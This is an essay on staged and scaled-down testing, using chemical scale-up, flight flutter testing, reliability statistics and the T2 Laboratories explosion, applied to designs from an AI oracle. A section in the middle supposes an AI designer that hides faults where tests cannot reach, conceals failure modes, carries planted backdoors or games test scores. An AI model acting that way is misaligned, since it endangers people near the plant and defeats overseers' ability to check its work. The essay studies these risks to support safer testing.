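# Staged, scaled-down and phased testing as a way to check AI designs with limited harm

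## What staged testing is, and what changes when an AI made the design

Staged testing means trying a design in steps of increasing size, exposure or realism, and deciding after each step whether to continue. Each decision point is called a gate, and testers should write down its criteria before the step begins. Chemical companies work this way when they take a process from the laboratory to the factory, as do drug developers, aircraft makers and software firms. Until recently, people made the designs that these companies tested.

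Suppose instead that a chemical company asks an oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions, for a cheaper way to make a bulk chemical. The oracle returns a recipe for a new catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed), a temperature and pressure, a drawing of the reactor, and a forecast of yield and safety. The company's chemists find no mistake in the answer, but they can't work out why it should be right. So they plan to run the reaction in a flask, then in a pilot plant (a small version of the production plant, built to learn how the process behaves), and only then in a factory. Chemists call this progression scale-up.

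*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes much the same arrangement for getting engineering work out of a highly capable AI whose inner workings nobody understands. People set a problem and assign computing resources, and the system's task ends when it delivers an answer. Current systems can do part of the chemical version. *Autocata* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that takes a plain-language request, generates candidate catalyst surfaces, discards those that break physical or geometric rules, and ranks the rest with machine-learned models of how atoms interact. Its output is a ranked list of materials, which is still far from a complete process with a reactor.

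### Capping harm and revealing faults

The flask and the pilot plant serve two purposes. They limit the damage if the design fails (this limit is called the harm cap here), and they reveal faults while their consequences are still small. People tend to call both "safety testing", which hides that an arrangement can do one well and the other hardly at all.

Carl Bosch, the engineer who turned Fritz Haber's laboratory synthesis of ammonia into an industry, used small reactors to search for catalysts. *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, his Nobel lecture (Bosch, 1932), describes how his group ran 24 of them day and night for years, in a search that grew to 20,000 separate tests. The small reactors gave no special trouble because air cooled their outer walls, so the steel that held the pressure stayed sound. This limited harm very well, but because the steel stayed cool, the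 tests could not show what happens to hot steel when it holds compressed hydrogen.

In 1910 the group built a larger tube, with walls about 30 millimetres thick and the heat applied from outside. Bosch put it in a reinforced concrete chamber, far from the busy parts of the works, because he had learned that hydrogen escaping at high pressure often catches fire by itself. Two of these tubes each ran for 80 hours and then burst. Hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon-bearing part of its structure, leaving the inner wall brittle and cracked. This was a latent fault, one that is present from the start but appears only later or under conditions not yet met. Nobody had foreseen it, and the group suspected nitrogen before hydrogen. Bosch had chosen the concrete and the distance to guard against fire, but they also protected the works from this failure, because a cap can limit harm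 even when the testers do not know what will go wrong.

Staged testing limits only the kinds of harm it was set up to limit. Concrete protected people near Bosch's tubes when they burst, but it would not have saved the metal inside. Bosch remarked that if the tubes had held osmium, one of the two metals that Haber had found to work so well, the bursts would have used up the world's supply, a few kilograms that the company had already bought.

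Early flight testing, by contrast, revealed faults but did little to limit harm. Flutter is an unstable vibration caused by the interaction of airflow with a structure's elasticity and inertia, and it often breaks the aircraft. According to *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), testers before 1935 usually flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether the structure stayed steady. If it didn't, they discovered the fault but lost the aircraft and perhaps the pilot.

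A little arithmetic keeps the two jobs apart. Let *C*₁ be the most damage that a failure can do at the first stage, *C*₂ the most it can do at the second, and so on up to full use at stage *n*. Let *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on be the chances that a fault in the design first shows itself at each of those stages. The expected damage from a faulty design is then at most

*q*₁*C*₁ + *q*₂*C*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*C*ₙ.

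Capping makes the early *C*s small, and revealing makes the fault more likely to show in the early stages. Suppose, using invented figures, that the possible damage is 1 for the flask, 100 for the pilot plant and 10,000 for the factory. If the fault shows in the flask half the time, in the pilot plant 40% of the time and in the factory 10% of the time, the sum is about 1,040, compared with 10,000 for a company that builds the factory straight away. Faults that show only in the factory account for 1,000 of that 1,040. If only full production can bring out the fault, the sum is 10,000 again, and testing in the flask and the pilot plant has not reduced it, however safe those tests were.

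### Four ways to cap harm

Testers have four basic means of keeping the early *C*s small, and each has a standard form.

- Use a smaller quantity of material or energy, as in a pilot plant.
- Expose fewer people or machines, as in a phased trial, where a drug goes to a few volunteers before it goes to hundreds.
- Put a physical or digital barrier round the test, as laboratories do when they assign a microbe to a containment level.
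- Put distance between the test and anything of value, as on a test range.

Three of these applied when Bosch's tubes burst, because the converter was smaller than a production unit and sat behind concrete in a remote spot.

Small quantities, limits on the number exposed, barriers and distance fail in different ways. Using a small quantity is the most reliable, because a few grams of reactants hold a limited amount of energy, whoever designed the reaction. Limiting the number exposed works as long as the harm stays with those exposed, which is a poor assumption for anything contagious. Barriers depend on upkeep and on people following routine. Distance depends on someone having forecast the worst case to work out how far is enough.

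These ways of limiting harm also differ in how much they reduce what a test can reveal. Shrinking a test changes its physics, as it did in Bosch's cool-walled reactors, so the most reliable limit on harm is often the one that reveals least about the full-sized design. Barriers and distance leave the test mostly unchanged, since a reactor in the desert can still be full-sized. Planners therefore have a reason to rely on small size first and on barriers and distance later, when only a large test can answer the remaining questions.

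### Envelope expansion

Flight testing has the best-ordered sequence of this kind. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely, and testers find its limits through envelope expansion. *The Right Stuff for AI*, a comparison of flight testing and AI by O’Connor, a former flight-test engineer, explains that they begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have most confidence in the design and the modelling, and move outwards step by step. For example, NASA (2026) planned to start the second flight of its X-59, an experimental supersonic jet, at a condition from the first flight, to check that the aircraft still behaved as expected after maintenance. It would reach about 230 mph at 12,000 feet and, after checks, go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. NASA (2026) reported in May that later flights had taken the jet to just under the speed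 of sound, and that the team had then stopped to review its progress before going supersonic. Engineers also compare the flight data with simulated predictions in real time, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*.

The order is useful because of that comparison. In flutter tests, as Kehoe describes them, engineers hold the aircraft at a steady speed, shake it, measure how fast the vibration dies away, and extend the trend to predict what will happen at the next speed. The steps give warning of a crash but would not make it less severe. When a KC-135 flew with new winglets, the vibration died away more and more slowly as speed rose, and the team ended the test in time.

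Kehoe acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Stability can disappear within a few knots, and the trend may not be linear. The most dangerous moment is the acceleration between two test points, when (at least in 1995) engineers had only live traces and their own experience to guide them. An aircraft can also pass because the test didn't shake it hard enough. In 1986 a small Australian aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, completed its flutter flights without incident. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently because the weather put more energy into the structure than the test had. In a 1950s test, a pilot kicked the rudder and saw nothing wrong, but small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower.

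O'Connor writes about testing AI systems, and he warns that the comparison is weaker there because the envelope of a system that keeps learning may keep changing. A catalyst proposed by an AI doesn't have this problem, since it is an ordinary object that stays the same from week to week. Envelope expansion should suit it fairly well, although what the testers don't know about it could still be a problem.

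### What an AI designer changes

The people doing the tests may have no idea why the design should work. Bosch's group was in a similar position with its iron catalysts, which were mixtures of a completely new type whose action it could explain only after many years of study. But the group had made the mixtures itself, and from the outset it had what Bosch called "a broadly correct idea" of them. It knew roughly where the safe middle of the operating range was. For the oracle's process, only the oracle can identify that middle. The company can start small, but as the air-cooled reactors show, a small test may not test the same thing as the full-scale process.

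People disagree about how much testers need to understand a design. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) argue that the people responsible for a design must both understand it well enough to judge its safety and test it, because understanding is fallible and tests are incomplete. On that view, the chemists should send the recipe back until somebody can explain it. But Göpfert and colleagues also expect that we will have to rely more on testing if AI erodes our understanding of technology. When a design is profitable, people seem more likely to rely on testing than to wait for an explanation.

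An AI-made design also changes where the forecasts come from. An X-59 engineer compares the aircraft with wind-tunnel results and with models that other people can inspect. The oracle's customers compare the reactor with the oracle's own prediction. If the oracle has misunderstood how hot steel behaves, the mistake will probably affect both the design and the safety margin, and an early match between the reactor and the prediction will reassure everyone for no good reason. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that the system that generates a design must have no authority to check it or to change the requirements. Drexler also separates the modules that propose designs from those that evaluate them, with simulation as a further service. Separation surely helps against an error in one module. It helps less if all the modules learned from the same material, and Drexler leaves open the question of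 which safety measures fail in the same way.

The harm cap should therefore not depend on the oracle. The company should size the concrete for the most energy the reactants could release and ignore the pressure the oracle predicts.

The last change is that the fault may be deliberate. Göpfert and colleagues distinguish several causes of bad designs. Plain errors come from lack of skill. Misalignment, in their sense, means that the system worked towards a different objective from the one people intended, often because some requirement seemed too obvious to state. Manipulation means that an outsider has tampered with the system, for instance by poisoning its training data or by hiding instructions that lead it to plant a backdoor. They add that the system itself may be the source of harm, for example by concealing ways the product can fail.

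For staged testing, the important distinction is between honest error and malice. The location of an honest fault doesn't depend on the test plan, so longer and more varied tests have a fair chance of finding it. A malicious designer that knows or guesses the plan can put the fault where the tests won't reach. Bosch's tubes failed by accident at 80 hours, so a three-day trial would have passed them, and someone who wanted to sabotage such a trial would look for exactly that kind of fault. Caps on the scale of a test, such as using only a few grams of material, still limit the harm if they rest on physics and not on the designer's word. But malice makes the tests less able to find faults, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the design is safe.

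Misalignment falls between the two. A system trained on test scores may produce designs that do well in tests and badly elsewhere, with no identifiable intent. Testers would see much the same results as with sabotage.

Even honest errors get harder to catch as AI designs improve. Göpfert and colleagues expect people to check less as mistakes become rarer, making each remaining mistake more likely to get through. People stop paying attention to a gate after forty "go" decisions in a row.

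### What each kind of evidence can show

Hardly anyone has measured how well staged testing works for AI designs. Göpfert and colleagues call their considerations theoretical and ask for empirical work. Most of the evidence therefore concerns designs by people, and different kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

Accident reports and first-hand accounts explain how a test went wrong. Bosch could describe how hydrogen cracked the steel because he had examined the burst tubes under a microscope. His account doesn't show how many other high-pressure trials of the period ended the same way or worse, and engineers whose concrete shielding failed were not invited to give Nobel lectures.

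Incident records at least contain counts. Kehoe cites 11 reported cases of flutter in control tabs on American military aircraft between 1947 and 1956, along with 21 cases of control-surface "buzz" near the speed of sound. Calculating a rate would require the number of aircraft and flights, which he does not give, and an estimate of unreported cases. Most records of laboratory and software failures likewise have decent counts of failures but poor data on how many opportunities for failure there were.

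Theory can set firm limits, including on how much a clean result from a small sample proves, but those limits hold only if the theory's assumptions are true. For an F-16 carrying a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the early measurements closely predicted the onset of instability. If the true curve had bent, the same calculation would have given a wrong answer that looked just as precise.

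These findings apply unevenly to AI designs. Concrete and distance limit harm in the same way whoever made the design, so the record of how caps on harm hold and fail should apply almost unchanged. The record of how often tests miss faults comes overwhelmingly from honest human error, and tests presumably miss more of the faults that a designer deliberately hides.

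## What a clean result from a small test can prove

A small test that ends without a failure shows that failures are not very common, and testers can calculate how common they could still be. Call each person, machine or run in the test a unit, and suppose that a fault strikes a share *p* of all units. A single unit escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the units fail or survive independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them escape, so that the testers miss the fault, is

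(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose six volunteers take a drug that harms one person in ten. The chance that all six stay well is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the trial is slightly more likely to miss the harm than to find it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of harm, testers solve 0.9ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*, the number of volunteers, and round up to 29.

| Share of units the fault strikes | Chance that six trials miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
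|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.994 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9994 | about 30,000 |

For a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault at least once, testers need about 3/*p* trials, where *p* is the share affected. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the number of trials, *n*, times *p* must be about 3. The same calculation gives the rule of three, which says that if none of *n* units fails, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies this rule to medicine. If nobody in a trial of 100 people has a particular adverse reaction, it may still affect up to 3% of later patients. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 has it, the limit is 0.3%.

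In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wanted surgeons to apply the rule of three whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it for samples above 30. With six volunteers, it gives an upper limit of 50% on the true rate, while the exact calculation gives 39%. If the true rate were above either limit, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. Neither limit is an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

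### How many miles show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, or about half of one per cent of it.

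Driving 275 million miles without a death is the most favourable case. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average and would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. Even a car twice as safe would finish without a death only about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed once deaths occur. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles and about 500 years. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

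More common harms are much easier to measure. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance required is 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months. A test can therefore be large enough to rule out frequent injuries but far too small to provide useful evidence about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation and other methods, with pilot studies before widespread use. The early period of public use then becomes another stage of the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that early release might make the cars safe sooner and save more lives, but crashes by cars that weren't ready could turn the public against the whole industry.

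Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It drove those miles while carrying passengers, so people were exposed to the risk before there was the evidence that a test before release would have been meant to provide. The total also can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million miles. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and it is based on the death rate on all American roads, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets and leaves out freeways.

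The data are more informative about less extreme crashes. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, covering 170.7 million miles, implies about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers on comparable streets would have had about 38. This is the company's own analysis, though it draws on crash reports that the federal regulator requires. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors because, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

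### Where testing runs out

Some designs have to be far safer than a car. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to confirm a very low failure rate by running the software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years,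 and one failure is still a poor basis for estimating a rate.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In the first program, the last bug that testers would have to remove to reach the target would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common bugs surface early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

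Littlewood and Strigini also found that if a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half. The chance that it will run for another 10*t* hours without failing is one in eleven. The observer must therefore see a billion hours of failure-free operation to have an even chance of a billion more.

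Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held to their basic message but rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but a simulated test leaves doubt about the simulation itself and about whatever program decides whether each output was correct. Meanwhile, the protection system of a proposed British reactor could fail no more than once in a billion calls, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor two decades before.

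The same difficulty arises with chemical plants, though the numbers are less extreme. Suppose the owners want at most one explosion per 10,000 years of operation. To show this by testing alone, they need about 30,000 plant-years without an explosion. A pilot plant that runs for one year without an explosion rules out only rates above three explosions a year.

The better response is to rely less on the estimated failure rate. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, analysts could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 calls. Engineers had to get any further reliability from separate safety mechanisms. The same reasoning favours a harm cap, because concrete of the right thickness limits the damage from an explosion whether the chance of one is one in a thousand or one in a million.

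### Harm that takes time to appear

A small test can also miss a fault because the harm comes late. If the rollout keeps expanding before the harm appears, a delayed fault can do more damage than a rare one.

Suppose a test runs in one-month stages that raise the total number of units exposed from 10 to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and the testers stop at the first failure. A fault that makes every unit fail immediately would damage only the first 10. If the same fault took slightly more than two months to appear, the first two stages would show no failures. By the time the first 10 units failed, the third stage would have begun and 1,000 units would have the fault. With one more month of delay, 10,000 would have it.

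If exposure multiplies by *g* at each stage, and *k* full stages fit into the delay before the harm appears, the fault will by then have reached *g*ᵏ times as many units as the first stage held. The only way to keep *k* at zero is for each stage to last longer than that delay. Testers should measure a stage's length from the day its last unit joined. If half the units joined in the final week, the testers have watched only half of them for long enough, and the *n* in the rule of three is half the number of units in the stage.

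Suppose a rare fault acts at once and strikes one unit in 1,000. A test of 1,000 units has a 37% chance of missing it, but a next stage that brings the total to 10,000 is nearly certain to find it, after about ten units have failed. More generally, if *n* units have come through clean and the total then rises to 10*n*, the rule of three allows up to 3/*n* failures for each of the 9*n* new units, or 27 failures, whether *n* is 100 or 100,000. Requiring a clean stage before each tenfold expansion therefore keeps the number of immediate failures in the next stage fairly small. It places no such limit on delayed failures, because the fault that causes them may already be present in every unit.

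Smaller steps help only if they slow overall growth. Doubling exposure every nine days has almost the same effect as raising it tenfold every thirty.

Under this rule, a schedule of five stages takes more than 25 years if a harm takes five years to appear. Testers can sometimes speed things up, and Butler and Finelli worked out when this is possible for software. A program that receives one input a day in service, but needs only a tenth of a second to process each one, could meet their one-in-a-billion standard after 1.32 years of testing. Testing can't be sped up this way for a flight-control program that already handles ten inputs a second. Engineers can also age a material faster with heat, provided the heat causes the same kind of damage as normal use.

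The testers must also know roughly how long a failure would take to appear. Bosch had no reason to expect trouble at 80 hours. With the oracle's reactor, the testers may have only the oracle's own estimate.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All these results assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use, and that the failure rate does not change with size, time or the designer's intent.

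Trials on many copies of a design are often not independent, because the copies share the same faults. If a program crashes on one particular date later in the year, running it on 1,000 machines for a week in March amounts to a single trial of that week and doesn't test the crash date at all. When that date arrives, all 1,000 machines will fail. The right value for *n* is the number of different conditions tested, which may be much smaller than the number of machines.

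Designs from different teams may share faults too. Engineers once proposed having several teams each write a version of the same program, then using the majority output. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, and they failed independently, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether failures were independent, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. An oracle asked for three separate reactor designs would probably repeat its mistakes at least as often as separate teams do.

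Tests also have to resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers have no method for converting a result from one setting to the other. For example, a catalyst may work for a year on purified laboratory gas, but the gas in a factory will probably be dirtier, and the rule of three gives no limit on the failure rate under those conditions.

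Size can also change the failure rate, as it did with Bosch's air-cooled reactors. A thousand clean runs in a flask therefore put an upper limit on the likely failure rate in flasks, but not in larger reactors.

If the failure rate is constant over time, testers can test more units instead of running each one longer. Kalra and Paddock rely on this when they count 100 cars driving for a year as 100 years of driving. This substitution would have failed badly with Bosch's tubes, because eighty tubes run for one hour each would have added up to 80 hours of operation without showing the damage that burst his two tubes. Butler and Finelli accept that a changing rate makes the problem harder, because testers must then sample every age that matters.

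When engineers fix a fault, they also change the system they are testing, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make it worse by any amount. Strictly, engineers should restart the clean record from zero after each fix. Few companies do this, and Waymo's 271 million miles presumably cover many versions of its software.

The calculation is least reliable when the designer is hostile. If the designer makes the fault stay inactive during testing, then *p* is zero in the test and the chance of missing the fault is 1 for every value of *n*. Testers would see a million clean trials from either a safe design or a sabotaged one, so the result gives them no reason to change their opinion.

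### How far prior knowledge can replace trials

Some statisticians object to the rule of three because it assumes that testers start with no knowledge, which is rarely true. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic, and says the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several risks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says it is "better to be candid than conservative", and argues that analysts should write down what they already know as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and then update it with the results.

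It also warns that different priors meant to represent ignorance can give conflicting advice. After six volunteers stay healthy, one standard prior gives the seventh a 1-in-8 chance of harm and another gives 1 in 14. Six results are too few to settle the matter, so the estimate depends heavily on which prior is used.

Testers who understand a mechanism well can need far fewer trials. In the simplest version, their understanding counts as *m* clean trials already run, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from about 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* + *m*). Chemists who know a reaction well enough to justify an *m* of 2,900 need only 100 new clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. Much of ordinary engineering depends on this kind of knowledge. Engineers understand steel and loads well enough that they don't have to build 3,000 bridges to test one design.

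Justifying *m* is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to claim an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but who will test it for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts, so the test adds very little, and the claim is only as good as the reasons for the earlier belief. Chemists who cannot explain why the oracle's catalyst works have few such reasons, so they have to move back towards the large samples.

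They might point instead to the oracle's record. If its last 40 designs all worked, and the chemists began with no opinion about it, the next one has a 41 in 42 chance of working, according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods. That is encouraging for a new paint but not for a reactor beside a town. The formula also assumes that the new design is similar to the previous 40, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. An oracle is most valuable when it proposes something unlike anything before it, and its record is least relevant to those designs because they don't fit this assumption.

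Even when the chemists don't understand the design, they can still work out from the energy in the reactants how bad a failure could be, though not how likely one is. They can also ask the oracle for only a small change to a process that has run safely for decades, so that most of what people learned over those decades still applies. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stepwise changes for the same reason. This works only while people understand how the parts affect one another, since strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to carry it.

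## Chemical scale-up: why a process that is safe in a flask can explode in a reactor

Enlarging a chemical process changes the chance of failure mainly because of heat. Many reactions are exothermic, meaning they give off heat. This heat is produced throughout the mixture but can leave only through a surface, such as the vessel's wall or a cooling coil. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much mixture but has only four times as much wall, so each litre has half as much surface to lose heat through. For vessels of the same shape, surface per litre is inversely proportional to the width, and therefore to the cube root of the volume.

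| Volume of vessel | Width compared with a one-litre flask | Surface per litre compared with the flask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 | 1 |
| 10 litres | 2.2 | 1/2.2 |
| 100 litres | 4.6 | 1/4.6 |
| 1,000 litres | 10 | 1/10 |
| 9,300 litres | 21 | 1/21 |

Measured heat losses agree fairly well with the geometry. Etchells's *Why Reactions Run Away*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), compares how much heat vessels lose per kilogram of contents for each degree that the contents are warmer than the surroundings. Ordinary laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts, and a 2.5-cubic-metre reactor typically loses about 0.5. The glassware therefore loses heat 6 to 12 times as fast per kilogram as the reactor, while size alone would suggest about 14 times.

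Suppose a reaction gives off 60 watts per kilogram. In glassware, it would settle at 10 to 20°C above room temperature. In a reactor without cooling, it would have to reach 120°C above room temperature to lose heat at 60 watts per kilogram, and by then it would be producing heat much faster than that. A chemist who has to warm the flask to keep such a reaction going could easily mistake it for a mild one, but Etchells warns that reactions of this sort can heat up substantially at full scale.

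### When a reaction runs away

Engineers make up for the missing surface with a cooling jacket, but a jacket has limits. As the mixture gets hotter, the rate of cooling rises in a straight line while the rate of heating rises exponentially, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in a bulletin on chemical accidents. Let *q*(*T*) be the heat that each litre produces at temperature *T*, *S*/*V* the surface per litre, *h* the heat that a unit of surface passes for each degree of difference, and *T*c the temperature of the coolant. The mixture holds a steady temperature when

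*q*(*T*) = *h* (*S*/*V*) (*T* − *T*c).

Plotted against temperature, the left side is a curve that bends upwards, and the right side is a straight line with a slope of *h* times *S*/*V*. In a small vessel the line is steep and crosses the curve twice. At the lower crossing the reactor is stable, because a slight rise in temperature increases the cooling more than the heating. Above the upper crossing, heating always exceeds cooling. As the vessel gets bigger, the line flattens and the crossings move towards each other until they meet and disappear. Heating then exceeds cooling at every temperature. The result is thermal runaway, in which the reaction heats itself faster and faster until the ingredients run out or the vessel breaks.

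Nikolai Semenov, a Soviet chemist, worked out in the 1920s when this happens. The limiting case is a line that just touches the curve, so that both the heights and the slopes match. With the usual exponential law for reaction rates, the mixture is then hotter than the coolant by

*T* − *T*c = *RT*²/*E*,

where *T* is in kelvin, *R* is the gas constant and *E*, the activation energy, measures how sharply the reaction speeds up when heated. The right-hand side is roughly the rise in temperature that makes the reaction 2.7 times as fast. For a reaction that doubles in speed every 10°C, it comes to about 14°C. If the contents of such a reactor sit steadily 14°C above the coolant, the reactor is already at the edge, however calm it looks.

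Semenov's condition ignores the consumption of reactants, so it somewhat overestimates the risk of runaway in reactions that use them up quickly. It also implies that the temperature at which a material runs away depends on the vessel. Etchells describes an explosion in a process vessel that held an unstable material. Published laboratory tests put the start of its decomposition at 270 to 299°C, but investigators later found that it would decompose at 153°C at plant scale.

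Such a gap is partly due to time. A large, well-insulated mass can warm by a fraction of a degree an hour for days before anyone notices, while a small sample loses that heat straight away. HSE's *Assessment of the applicability of Dewar tests for screening hazardous waste treatment* examined a small-scale test in which technicians mix wastes in a vacuum flask and watch for heating. The proposed test time of ten minutes could be too short to detect a runaway.

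### Mixing and hot spots

Semenov's condition also assumes that the whole mixture is at one temperature. This is reasonable for a flask, where a stirrer evens out the temperature in seconds. In turbulent flow, a stirrer would need about 440 times as much power per litre to mix a vessel 21 times as wide just as quickly, so engineers accept slower mixing. A freshly added ingredient can then react where it gathers, creating a hot spot that a thermometer elsewhere doesn't detect. The ingredient can also build up without reacting, because the stirrer has stopped or the mixture is too cold, and then react all at once.

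Without stirring, the time heat takes to escape from the middle of a material grows with the square of its width. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, includes a fatal example. In 2001, during an abandoned startup at the BP Amoco Polymers plant in Georgia, workers diverted molten plastic into a waste tank. A cupful of this plastic would presumably have hardened all the way through, but in the tank only the outer 3 to 5 inches hardened, which blocked the vents. The core stayed hot and kept decomposing into gas, and the tank failed as workers tried to open a cover, killing three people.

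### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, to blend solvents, and later decided to make a petrol additive. Neither had worked with reactive processes before. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) follows the process from the laboratory bench to the explosion.

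The chemist worked from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor during 2000 and 2001 to establish the chemistry and find the highest yield. He reported no extreme heating, and the reactor never needed cooling and occasionally needed warming. T2 then built a full production plant around a second-hand 2,450-gallon reactor. The Board's account mentions no pilot plant in between. The new reactor held about 9,300 times as much, so if the two had the same shape, each litre had about one twenty-first as much surface through which to lose heat.

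The first full-sized batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during the first of its three steps. T2 added cooling to that step and started another batch. The reaction ran away in Batch 5, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. The owners changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to isolate the problem. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. At Batch 42, in July 2005, T2 made its batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of any new analysis. The reaction could now release a third more heat, but the reactor had the same cooling jacket.

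On 19 December 2007, T2 was making Batch 175. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the engineer, who had come back to help in a control room 50 feet from the reactor. It injured 32 others, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses, and threw debris up to a mile away.

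Investigators concluded that only a lack of cooling could explain the runaway, after considering contamination, wrong quantities, overheating and poor mixing. Poor mixing would have slowed this reaction. The cooling jacket used city water, and the operator had no backup supply that he could turn on quickly. T2 did no preventive maintenance and ran cooling system parts until they failed. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or mineral scale could have stopped the cooling, and the Board did not settle on one.

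Even if all 174 batches had gone perfectly, the rule of three shows that the failure rate could still have been as high as about one in 58. T2's record was worse, because three of the first ten batches had already shown the hazard. If the owners had written down beforehand that any uncontrolled heating would stop production, they would have gone back to the laboratory after Batch 5. Instead, they expected the operators to manage each surprise, and by the end the staff expected the engineer to be able to control any future one.

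### A reaction just beyond the tested range

The reactor got hot because it lost cooling, but most of the explosion's force came from another reaction. Above 390°F (199°C), one of T2's ingredients starts to react with the solvent, which releases far more energy than the intended reaction. The chemist's 110 test batches never went above 380°F (193°C), and even 11,000 batches in the same range would not have revealed the hazard.

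The plant normally ran this step at about 350°F (177°C), which was 40°F (22°C) below the start of the solvent reaction. Once the cooling failed, the intended reaction could heat the mixture through that gap by itself. *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, an industry group within the American Chemical Society, cites a general rule that batch reactors should stay at least 100°C below the start of any known dangerous reaction. Under that rule, T2 would have had to keep its process at about 100°C. According to the Roundtable, the plant regularly reached about 190°C, which leaves even less margin than the Board's figure of 177°C.

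T2's owners probably didn't know about the solvent reaction. The Board searched the literature and found little on making the additive besides patents, which generally describe the chemistry but not the hazards. A 1960 patent did suggest that the ingredient and the solvent react slightly above T2's normal temperature.

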